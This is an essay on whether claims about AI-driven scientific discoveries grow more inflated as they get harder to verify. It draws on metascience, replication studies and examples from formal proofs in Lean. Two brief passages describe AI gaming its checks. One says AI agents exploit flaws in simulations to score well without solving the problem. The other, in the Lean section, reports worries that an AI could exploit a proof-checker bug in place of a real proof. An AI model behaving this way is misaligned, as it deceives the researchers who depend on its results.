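# Verification difficulty as a predictor of inflated claims about AI scientific capability

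## What makes a scientific claim hard to verify

Companies and universities now regularly announce scientific discoveries that they credit, wholly or partly, to artificial intelligence. A stranger can check some of these claims on a laptop, but others will stay open until patients have taken a drug for years. A claim's decisive check is the test that would settle it for a competent sceptic, and its *verification difficulty* is how costly, slow, noisy, ambiguous or closed to outsiders that test is. It seems plausible that people overstate more when nobody can easily catch them. If so, claims that are harder to check are more likely to be *inflated*, meaning that they go beyond the evidence on whether the result is true, whether it is new, how much of the work the AI did, or how much the result matters. Anyone who uses these announcements to judge how soon AI will automate research needs to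 know whether this is right.

Some scientific claims are much easier to verify than others. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, produced by an internal model. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polyhedron's diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route. According to the conjecture, some polynomial in the number of faces and the dimension always bounds the diameter. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the disproof without having looked at it, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof.

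A sceptic can check a Lean proof of a conjecture by running Lean on the files, and any bad step will fail. The remaining risk is that the formal statement is not quite the conjecture people had in mind. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that translating an informal problem into formal language can introduce errors. To rule that out, a specialist has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the proof.

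The other example comes from Google and Yale University. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, October 2025) describes a prediction by C2S-Scale, an AI model for analysing single cells. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the surface signals that immune cells respond to. The model predicted that silmitasertib, a drug that blocks the enzyme CK2, would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune-signalling protein, was already present. In laboratory-grown human cells, the drug alone had no effect, but combining it with low-dose interferon increased the display by roughly 50%.

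Another laboratory could repeat that experiment, and if the 50% did not recur, the claim about cells would be in doubt. The claim about a "potential cancer therapy pathway" is harder to verify. Azizi and Perozzi write that the real test comes first in the lab and eventually in the clinic. Even a failed trial might not refute the claim, since the dose, the type of tumour or the number of patients could explain the failure.

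### Five components of difficulty

**Cost** is the money, labour and equipment that the decisive check requires. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market. That figure overstates the cost of checking a single claim, because it includes failed candidates and the cost of tying up capital. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* separates these out and gives a mean of $340 million for the clinical development of one approved drug, which is still more than any sceptical outsider can pay. Costs also change over time. Tomašev and colleagues note that the price of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years.

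**Delay** is how long it takes to get an answer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the time from the first human trial to approval at about 10.5 years for 2011–2020: 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review. Even a claim that is trivial to make can be slow to check. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test on a general population. Delay matters separately from cost because investors, journalists and other researchers act on an announcement when it appears, long before the result is known.

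**Noise** is the chance that a check gives the wrong answer. Lean has very little of it, while measurements of the physical world have more. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of Walter Sydney Adams, who announced in 1924 that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift predicted by general relativity. His measurements and theoretical assumptions were both flawed, and critics used the episode against Einstein's theory for decades. In medicine, noise comes from differences between patients, and trials reduce it by enrolling more of them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI may make this harder. The more precisely a treatment targets one kind of patient, the fewer suitable volunteers there are, and the longer a trial must recruit before researchers can tell a real effect from chance.

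**Disagreement over what counts as success** makes a claim hard to check even when the data are good. Mathematicians had fixed the wording of the Hirsch problem long before OpenAI's model solved it, but in drug and materials research, as Cornelio and colleagues observe, "discovery" often means only that someone has proposed a promising compound and not yet tested whether it works. Two people can then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the result counts as a discovery. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) lists significance thresholds, definitions and sampling assumptions among the rules that fields commonly leave implicit. A checker who does not know such a rule cannot notice when a claim breaks it.

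**Access** is whether outsiders can obtain or use the data, materials, instruments or AI model needed for the check. A physicist who doubts a particle experiment may need time on the Large Hadron Collider, and a chemist may need the actual sample. On access, the order of difficulty of the two opening examples is reversed, because Google released C2S-Scale to researchers, while OpenAI's model remains internal.

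These five components are for comparing cases. Nobody has validated them as a scale, and no formula combines them, so any ranking of claims by difficulty rests partly on judgement. Their closest precursor is the list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which holds that AI is easiest to train on tasks with an objective truth, fast checking, checking at scale, low noise, and a way to rank better and worse answers. The two lists overlap considerably, but the earlier one is about training, so it omits outsiders' access because a company can train a model against a test that nobody else may see.

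### Four assertions in one announcement

A report of an AI discovery usually makes four claims: that the result is true, that it is new, that the AI did it, and that it matters. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) makes a similar division for scientific papers in general, into validity, novelty and significance. Ma argues that validity is often the most laborious to check, since a reviewer can form a first impression of novelty and significance from an abstract and a knowledge of the field. This division leaves out the AI's share of the work, which has to be included when an announcement is interesting mainly for what it reveals about AI.

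The Hirsch result reverses Ma's usual order. Its truth is the easiest part to verify, and its novelty is nearly as easy because the problem was famous and open. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a collaborative online project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. The AI's share of the work is harder to verify. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions the model received or the amount of human steering. Lean cannot fill these gaps, since it checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. As for importance, Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The conjecture bears on the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner of a polyhedron,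 but working software adds many tricks to that method, and the smallest counterexample has a dimension of about 10 to the power 10¹⁹. Huiberts also thinks the result ends all hope of a fast simplex method of the traditional kind, which is a large consequence for theory. A reader needs a specialist to weigh the practical and theoretical importance against each other, but does not need to wait long for that judgement.

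The pattern is different for silmitasertib. The cell result is moderately hard to verify, and the medical promise is very hard to verify. Checking novelty takes some care. Scientists had already linked the enzyme CK2 to the immune system. Azizi and Perozzi claim only that nobody had reported silmitasertib increasing this display of immune signals. Checking that claim requires searching the literature and deciding how similar an earlier finding must be to count as the same one. The AI's contribution is easier to assess than in the Hirsch case. The researchers set the question and designed a simulated screen of more than 4,000 drugs, the model made the predictions, and people ran the experiments. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat the screen, but this will not tell them why the team picked silmitasertib from the hits.

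The importance of the silmitasertib finding depends on what happens in patients, and most drug candidates are never approved. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance of approval below 1% for products still in preclinical research. For those that reach human trials, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* gives about 10%, and In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 6.7% for 2023, from a dataset of 10,954 development programmes. None of these rates fits exactly, because silmitasertib was an existing compound in a new role, but they suggest that a "potential" treatment is unlikely to be approved. Sometimes even the discoverers cannot judge a finding's importance. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the company does not know what its enzyme system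 does.

A single grade for a whole announcement would hide differences in accuracy among its claims. OpenAI could have a correct proof and still exaggerate how independently its model worked. A drug company could be candid about its software but far too optimistic about its molecule.

### The hypothesis and how it could fail

The hypothesis is that claims that are harder to verify tend to be more inflated. Because the four assertions can be assessed separately, the pattern should also hold within a single announcement, with the most overstatement in the assertions that are hardest to check.

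A fair test has to separate inflation from failure by comparing what people said with what their evidence supported at the time. Most drug candidates fail, but a company that described its molecule as an untested candidate did not inflate its claim, even if the molecule later fails in a trial. Someone can also overstate weak evidence and turn out to be right by luck. Hard-to-check claims have thinner evidence behind them, so counting thin evidence alone as inflation would make the hypothesis true by definition.

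Several outcomes would count against the hypothesis that verification difficulty predicts inflated claims. People might inflate easily checked claims as often and as badly as other claims. Researchers in fields where checking is slow might have learned to hedge, making their announcements more careful than those in other fields. Or inflation might depend on something else, such as how much money the announcer stands to make, with difficulty adding nothing to the prediction.

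Inflation usually comes to light only after somebody has checked, so the claims that are hardest to check will tend to look more accurate than they are. This makes any real association between verification difficulty and inflation look weaker. A second effect can make the association look stronger. If verifier's law is correct, AI is better at tasks with easy checks, so announcements about those tasks will hold up more often even if everyone is equally tempted to exaggerate. This second effect matters little to a forecaster who only wants to know which claims to discount, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to reduce inflation by improving the checks.

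Metascience, the empirical study of how reliable research is, gives independent reasons to expect an association between verification difficulty and inflated claims. These reasons come from replication studies and from calculations of what share of positive findings are true. The seven cases that follow are ordered from easiest to hardest to check: mathematical proofs, designed proteins and a new enzyme system, new materials, predictions from biomedical data, hypotheses from AI scientist systems, a drug in clinical trials, and reports that AI is speeding up research. Seven cases are too few for statistics, and the order is only rough because a case can be easy to check on one component of verification difficulty and hard on another.

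### Cheap claims and costly checks

Overstatement in science is much older than AI, but AI has made it easier to produce claims that can be overstated. Cornelio and colleagues argue that generative models now propose hypotheses far faster than experts can test them, and that many of these hypotheses have little connection to data or established theory. Cory-Wright, a member of the same group, adds in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the same rate. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of an additional hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays the same, so automating ideas would only move the backlog to the laboratory.

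Ma explains why this should weaken the filters that science already has. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which screened out many unserious claims before any reviewer saw them. The filters hold only while checking every claim takes no more effort than the research community can supply. If each check takes effort *c*, there are *N* claims, and the community's total capacity is *K*, then the share of claims that anyone can check is at most *K*/(*cN*). If *N* grows tenfold and nothing else changes, that ceiling falls to a tenth of its previous value.

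There are signs of such growth. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related areas that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by October 7, 2026. The papers were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues". Ma also reports that in October 2025 the preprint server arXiv began requiring prior peer review for computer science survey articles, after AI had made them quick to write. This second example is evidence of a surge in papers but not in false discoveries, since surveys rarely announce new discoveries.

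The argument is also weakest in mathematics, because AI can write the formal proofs that Lean checks, and *c* falls there as generation gets easier. Cornelio and colleagues doubt that the method can spread widely, since the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to reason from; quantum mechanics and gravity, for instance, are not consistent with each other. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* proposes a partial substitute, in which an AI spells out the assumptions that a researcher left unstated and the researcher approves or rejects each one. This would help with unwritten rules but would not reduce measurement noise or shorten trials.

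Ma thinks better AI won't close the gap by itself, for two reasons. First, people who profit from plausible papers, such as the paper mills that sell them, can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Second, one improved generator can produce thousands of claims, while a checker has to check them one at a time. The first reason seems strong. The second relies on tests in which automated checkers missed many serious errors, but those tests predate the models of late 2026, so it may not hold for newer models.

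The need for physical experiments is a firmer obstacle to verification. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that mining existing records and running simulations, two ways AI might avoid experiments, are useful mainly for discarding bad ideas early. Medical records show which things occur together but don't establish what causes what. Simulations only approximate real processes, and AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the problem. To learn whether silmitasertib and interferon help people with cancer, researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

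## What metascience shows about weak checking and false positives

A false positive is a reported finding that is not true. Nobody can count false positives directly, so metascientists either calculate how many to expect or repeat published studies and see which results recur. The calculations give clear reason to expect more false positives where checking is weak. The repeated studies confirm that exaggeration is common in several fields, but provide only weak evidence that it gets worse as checking gets harder.

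### How bias reduces the share of true findings

The best-known calculation comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. It treats a scientific field as a large set of hypotheses, each either true or false, which researchers test one by one. Five quantities describe the field:

- *R*, the pre-study odds, is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test.
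- α is the chance that a study of a false hypothesis comes out positive by luck, usually 0.05.
- β is the chance that a study of a true hypothesis misses the effect. The chance of detecting it, 1 − β, is the study's *power*.
- *u*, the bias, is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of reported positive findings that are true.

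For every false hypothesis, the field tests *R* true ones. Unbiased studies detect (1 − β)*R* of these and miss β*R*. Bias turns a fraction *u* of the misses into positives, which adds *u*β*R*. The false hypothesis comes out positive by luck with probability α. With probability 1 − α it should come out negative, but bias turns a fraction *u* of those negatives into positives too, which adds *u*(1 − α). Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives:

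PPV = ([1 − β]*R* + *u*β*R*) / (*R* + α − β*R* + *u* − *u*α + *u*β*R*)

Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, so the ratio of true to false hypotheses (*R*) is 0.25. With power of 0.8 and α of 0.05, unbiased studies yield 160 true positives and 40 false ones. They also miss 40 true effects and correctly report 760 negatives, so bias toward positive results can add at most 40 true positives but up to 760 false ones.

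| Bias (*u*) | True positives | False positives | PPV | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 162 | 78 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 420 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

The last column comes from writing the same formula in odds. Before the study, the odds that a hypothesis is true are *R*. A positive finding multiplies them by:

(power + *u*[1 − power]) / (α + *u*[1 − α])

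Without bias, the multiplier is 0.8/0.05 = 16, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 4 to 1. With *u* at 0.5, a positive finding hardly changes what a reader should believe. If researchers reported every analysis as positive, *u* and the multiplier would both be 1, and PPV would fall to 0.20, the share of the field's hypotheses that were true to begin with.

Low power also reduces PPV. If power in the example were 0.24, PPV would be 0.55 even without bias. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) reports a mean power of 0.24 to detect small effects across 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, with no improvement over time.

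A low *R* can make positive results even less reliable. Ioannidis imagines a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With power of 0.6, a result that just reaches significance raises the chance that a variant matters from about 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. With a bias of 0.1, the chance rises only to 4.4 in 10,000. An AI system that proposes thousands of hypotheses with little selection would put researchers in a similar position.

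### The dispute over the model

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that the argument is partly circular. In Ioannidis's examples, only large randomised trials and pooled analyses of them produce findings that are more likely true than false, and Ioannidis had assumed from the outset that the hypotheses in these studies had at least an even chance of being true. Goodman and Greenland attribute the problem to two assumptions. The model counts only whether a result is significant, so a p-value of 0.001 carries no more weight than one of 0.05. The bias term also drastically weakens the evidence from every study, even at the 10% that Ioannidis treats as minimal. A calculation supports their point about bias. If α is 0.001 and power stays at 0.8, an unbiased positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis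 is true by 800, but a bias of only 0.05 reduces the multiplier to about 16.

Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the formula accepts any value of α, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. Ioannidis added that even without bias, PPV is probably below 0.5 for most research that is neither randomised nor large. The reply also gives 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*) as the limit of PPV as α and β shrink towards zero. With *R* at 0.25 and *u* at 0.5, the limit is 0.33, so most of the field's positive findings would be false however large the samples were.

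Goodman and Greenland are right to object to the claim in Ioannidis's title, that most published research findings are false, because it depends on values of *R* and *u* that he assumed. Their longer paper, *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature* (2007), calls the claim "as yet unproven". But the hypothesis about verification difficulty requires PPV to fall as bias rises, which happens whenever power exceeds α, even if most findings are true.

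A more important limitation here is that the model classes hypotheses only as true or false and ignores the size of effects. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* re-examines this assumption. If a researcher reports a real effect as five times its actual size, the claim is inflated, but the finding still counts as true when PPV is calculated.

### Why weak checking should increase bias

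Ioannidis's formula has no term for how hard a finding is to check, so linking it to verification difficulty takes a further argument. Bias grows when researchers can analyse their data in many ways and have a reason to prefer one answer. Ioannidis therefore expects more true findings where the outcome is unequivocal, such as death, than where researchers can choose among rating scales, as in schizophrenia. He also expects fewer true findings where analytical methods are still experimental and researchers report only their best results, and his 2005 paper gives artificial intelligence as its example of such methods.

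These cases all involve disagreement over what counts as success. Delay and restricted access should work differently. They make it less likely that anyone will soon expose a wrong result, but they don't give a researcher more ways to reach a positive one. High costs also lead to small studies, which lowers statistical power.

This can happen without fraud. Smaldino and McElreath argue that scientific incentives can favour poor methods, and they observe that common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results, true or false, more likely. Such methods spread when checks are too weak to weed them out. The practical effect of the incentives is less certain. The team behind a large Brazilian replication project wrote, in a response to reviewers published in eLife's *Peer review process*, that the link between pressure to publish and poor reproducibility "remains a speculation",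 supported mainly by indirect evidence.

A finding can also be hard to verify without being especially prone to bias. Large randomised trials are among the slowest and most expensive studies in science, yet Ioannidis rates their findings among the most credible. If a treatment starts with an even chance of working, a positive result from a good trial is true about 85% of the time. The trial is the decisive check, and researchers report the finding after running it. Inflation is more likely when people announce a claim before an expensive check has been done, as with silmitasertib and cancer.

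Researchers can also limit bias by preregistration, which means publicly specifying their outcome measures and analyses before they see the data. With a registered report, a journal also agrees, before the results exist, to publish the study. Researchers can estimate *u* by comparing the share of positive results in such studies with the share in ordinary ones, provided that both groups test equally plausible hypotheses.

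### Positive results across the sciences

*"Positive" results increase down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) looked for signs of bias by comparing how often papers in different fields reported support for their hypotheses. The sample covered all disciplines and consisted of 2,434 papers that stated they had tested a hypothesis. Fanelli reasoned that data and theory constrain researchers less in "softer" sciences, so their biases should produce more positive results.

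As expected, Fanelli found that the odds of a positive result were around five times higher in psychology and psychiatry, and in economics and business, than in space science, after adjusting for whether a discipline was pure or applied and whether a paper tested one hypothesis or several. The odds were 2.3 times higher in the social sciences than in the physical sciences, with biology in between.

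However, a positive result is not necessarily false, and the number of positive results in a field does not show what share of them are false. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, a bias of 0.5 produces 600 positive findings, and 70% of them are false. A field with no bias that tested 750 true hypotheses and 250 false ones would report about 612 positive findings, and 98% of them would be true.

This defence is limited because, without bias, the share of positive results cannot exceed the studies' power, even if every hypothesis is true. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, extracted 3,066 claims from 200 papers and estimated that 90% were statistically significant. To reach that figure without selection, researchers would need power of at least 90% and almost no false hypotheses. Some selection in these fields is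 therefore nearly certain, but the figure does not show whether physicists select less.

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou disputed Fanelli's ranking in 2014. According to Fanelli's *Response to de Winter and Dodou (2014)*, they found similar shares of non-significant results across the sciences when they searched papers for p-values, but the physical sciences did not fit the predicted order when they searched for phrases. Fanelli replied that their subject categories overlapped and that they had mixed pure with applied disciplines, although the original pattern appeared only in the pure ones. Positive results had also increased fastest in the social sciences, as Fanelli's theory predicts. But Fanelli conceded that the overall frequency of positive results depends heavily on how one measures it. This weakens the 2010 ranking, which compared those frequencies using a single measure.

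Fanelli's ranking doesn't follow overall verification difficulty either. A sceptic may need a telescope or a spacecraft to repeat work in space science, while many psychology experiments need only volunteers and a questionnaire. If the ranking does reflect bias, then noise and disagreement over what counts as success probably matter more than cost or access.

### What replication projects found

Replication gives more direct evidence, because a second team tests the claim itself. In the example with a bias of 0.5, a successful replication by an unbiased team raises PPV from 0.30 to 0.87. If the second team is as biased as the first, PPV rises only to 0.42. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) notes that of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases that researchers had studied at least three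 times, only six replicated consistently.

Tyner and colleagues did their work for SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that also tested ways of predicting which findings would replicate. Teams repeated 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. They used the original materials where they could, submitted their plans for review in advance, and made their studies large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

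In the SCORE replications, 55% of the claims produced a significant result in the original direction, or 49% when each paper counted once. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Bias may not explain all of that fall, because the teams repeated only positive findings, and studies that overestimate an effect by luck are more likely to be positive. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

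SCORE found no clear sign that harder-to-check papers replicate less often. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance, and the education figure is based on 13 papers. Collecting new data usually takes more work than reusing existing records, but papers replicated at similar rates with new data (48%) and existing data (51%).

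How the papers were selected could be hiding a relationship. Teams began work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, and the main filter was whether they could do the study with the time and money available. Tyner and colleagues say that resource-intensive research could plausibly replicate better, worse or equally well.

*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) included a rating of difficulty. The initiative's coordinators sampled experiments from papers by researchers in Brazil and sent the methods, without the results, to laboratories around the country. Each experiment used one of three common techniques: the MTT assay (a chemical test on cells), a measurement of gene activity by PCR, or a maze test of anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories completed 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that had not seen the replication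 results accepted 90 of these replications, covering 45 experiments.

Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the team applied. The median difference between an experiment's two groups fell from 80% in the originals to 8% in the replications. The replications differed more from the originals than from one another, so ordinary variation between laboratories cannot explain the whole gap. Problems in the published results probably explain part of it.

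Before the experiments began, 70 researchers rated how technically challenging the replications would be. Effects shrank more in the experiments they expected to be harder, as the hypothesis predicts, with a rank correlation of 0.34 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract reports that effects shrank less in these experiments, but the detailed results and the discussion both contradict this, so the abstract is probably wrong.

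This is still weak support. The Initiative tested many possible predictors and warns that most of the correlations could plausibly have arisen by chance. In their response to reviewers, the researchers add that they highlighted the largest correlations, the ones chance is most likely to have exaggerated.

Laboratories strayed further from the agreed protocol in experiments that the raters had considered harder, so effects may have shrunk because the replications went wrong rather than because the original researchers had exaggerated. This is a general problem with studying verification difficulty through replication, since a hard check is more likely to fail even when the claim is true.

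The Brazilian project also covered only experiments that were relatively easy to replicate. It excluded those estimated to cost more than 5,000 reais per replication (about $1,300 at the time) and those that too few of its laboratories could perform. Even so, laboratories departed from their preregistered protocols in 95% of replications, often because cells or animals did not behave as expected. An earlier project in cancer biology did not finish 74% of its planned replications, which the Initiative attributes to that project's more complex experiments. The claims that are hardest to check therefore tend to be missing from the data.

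### How false theories can persist

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, built a mathematical model in which a lack of experimental evidence can prevent false theories from being eliminated. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that it only slows their elimination.

In the model, two paradigms, or general frameworks for research, compete, and one describes the world better. Tenured scientists train students in their own paradigm, and a randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post. Work in the better paradigm is better on average, but evaluators favour candidates who share their views. Power here is the chance that an unbiased evaluator would reject a candidate from the worse paradigm, *a* is the chance that the same evaluator would reject a candidate from the better one, and ε is the strength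 of the favouritism. If power is at least *a* + ε/(1 + ε), the better paradigm always wins in the end. If power is lower, the better paradigm dies out when too few scientists hold it at the start.

Suppose unbiased evaluators would reject 40% of candidates from the better paradigm and 50% from the worse one. Favouritism makes evaluators from the better paradigm a fifth less likely to reject a good candidate or accept a bad one, and evaluators from the worse paradigm a fifth more likely to make either mistake. The better paradigm then disappears if fewer than about 22% of tenured scientists hold it at first. If power rises from 50% to 60%, the better paradigm wins however few supporters it starts with.

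Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with episodes from history. Copernicus published a sun-centred model of the solar system in 1543, but few astronomers accepted it until Galileo's telescope provided a strong test after 1609. Doctors sometimes ignored good evidence. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients who were bled early had a 76% higher death rate than those bled later. A leading medical textbook still recommended some bloodletting in 1942.

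The historical episodes were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot also test it, and the model concerns whole research traditions, not single announcements. The model does show how weak checks could do lasting harm instead of only delaying the truth. The bloodletting episode also illustrates that an easy check achieves little if a profession does not reward people for acting on it.

### Convincing results from generative AI

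*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) extends Ioannidis's argument to generative AI. It compares how often a result looks convincing when the claim is true with how often it does when the claim is false. The ratio of these probabilities plays the same role as the multiplier in Ioannidis's odds form, with "looks convincing" in place of "is statistically significant". Developers train generative models to produce plausible output. The paper argues that unless the training also includes verification, false results will look convincing more often and the ratio will approach 1, where publication would be no evidence that a finding is true.

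"Phantom evidence" is the amount by which an observer overestimates this ratio, measured on a logarithmic scale. An observer who sees a detailed, fluent result may assume that a system would produce it by luck only once in a million tries. But the system may be able to produce only a few kinds of output, most of them convincing. In the paper's illustration, a false result looks convincing one time in 50, and a researcher tries 20 analyses and reports the best. The chance of getting at least one convincing false result is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If true results look convincing 90% of the time, the real ratio is about 2.7, while the observer believes it is 900,000. With *R* at 0.25, PPV would be only 0.40. Data leakage, in which a model's training data includes the test data, would reduce PPV further.

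Changing the test can restore much of the evidence lost to weak checking. Kamitani and Shirakawa discuss AI systems that use brain activity to reconstruct what a person is looking at. If judges ask only whether the picture looks realistic, they might accept 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones, a ratio of 1.06. If the reconstruction has to identify the true image among 100 candidates, the rates might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90.

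Those rates are hypothetical, but Shirakawa and colleagues, including Kamitani, also reanalysed a published reconstruction study. When the researchers scored pictures on the same image features used to build them, the pictures matched the correct image about 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. An independent pixel comparison gave a result near chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend running the whole procedure on cases where the target is absent and counting how often a convincing result still appears.

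The argument implies that AI should do more damage where checking is hard. Lean rejects a false theorem however fluent the writing is, but a reader of an AI-generated hypothesis about a disease may have little to judge it by except its plausibility. However, the argument describes a mechanism, and most of its numbers are illustrations. The paper also cites an experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT-written abstracts for genuine ones, but that tested whether people could recognise AI writing, not whether AI had led scientists to false conclusions.

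The most important step in the link between verification difficulty and inflated claims therefore rests mostly on modelling. Bias lowers PPV as a matter of arithmetic, and the replication projects have measured large falls in effect size in social science and biomedicine. It is much less certain that bias rises as verification gets harder. Fanelli compared disciplines instead of measuring difficulty, SCORE found no clear trend, and the Brazilian correlation is modest and has another possible explanation.

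These projects also measured whether results recur, not whether researchers had claimed more than their evidence supported. Tyner and colleagues draw a similar distinction: "The problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." Metascience thus justifies some extra suspicion of hard-to-check claims, but it does not show how much to discount them.

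## Mathematical proofs by AI

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof more easily than almost any other scientific result, so if verification difficulty predicts inflation, claims about proofs should be among the least inflated. The events of 2026 fit that prediction on whether the proofs were correct, since computer checks confirmed several famous AI proofs within days or weeks. But mathematicians kept arguing about questions that proof checkers don't assess, such as which ideas were new, who deserved credit and what the proofs were good for.

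### How a proof checker works

A few results are short enough to check without special software. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who now works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map is reversible whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. As Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, Alpöge's map has a constant determinant of −2 but sends several points to the same place, so it is not reversible. A reader who knows some calculus can confirm both facts from the formula.

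Most important proofs are long, and referees miss mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the Lean theorem prover to formally verify a complicated new proof. A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms and the rules of logic. People could check one by hand in theory, but *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) points out that the number of steps makes a computer necessary.

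Lean uses type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which every object has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, while a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a computer only has to confirm mechanically that the object has the right type.

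People and AI systems can find a proof by any method. Lean converts what they write into a long raw proof and passes it to the *kernel*, a small program that checks it against the rules. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

Formal proofs used to take so much work that few mathematicians wrote them. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof of the same theorem, congratulated the company in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

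AI has also made people worry more about the kernel itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that AI models helped find in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had never seen an AI agent try this unless told to. One defence is to run the raw proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

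### What people still have to check

A proof checker guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) shows how that statement can differ from the intended theorem. Someone might formalise Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A mistake is more dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem.

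An expert can often spot such a mistake in a line or two of code, but some statements depend on many definitions that Mathlib lacks. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines just to state.

Readers also have to check that the code covers the result they care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, so the company did not inflate its claims here. Still, a reader who assumed that Lean had checked every result that came with Lean code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

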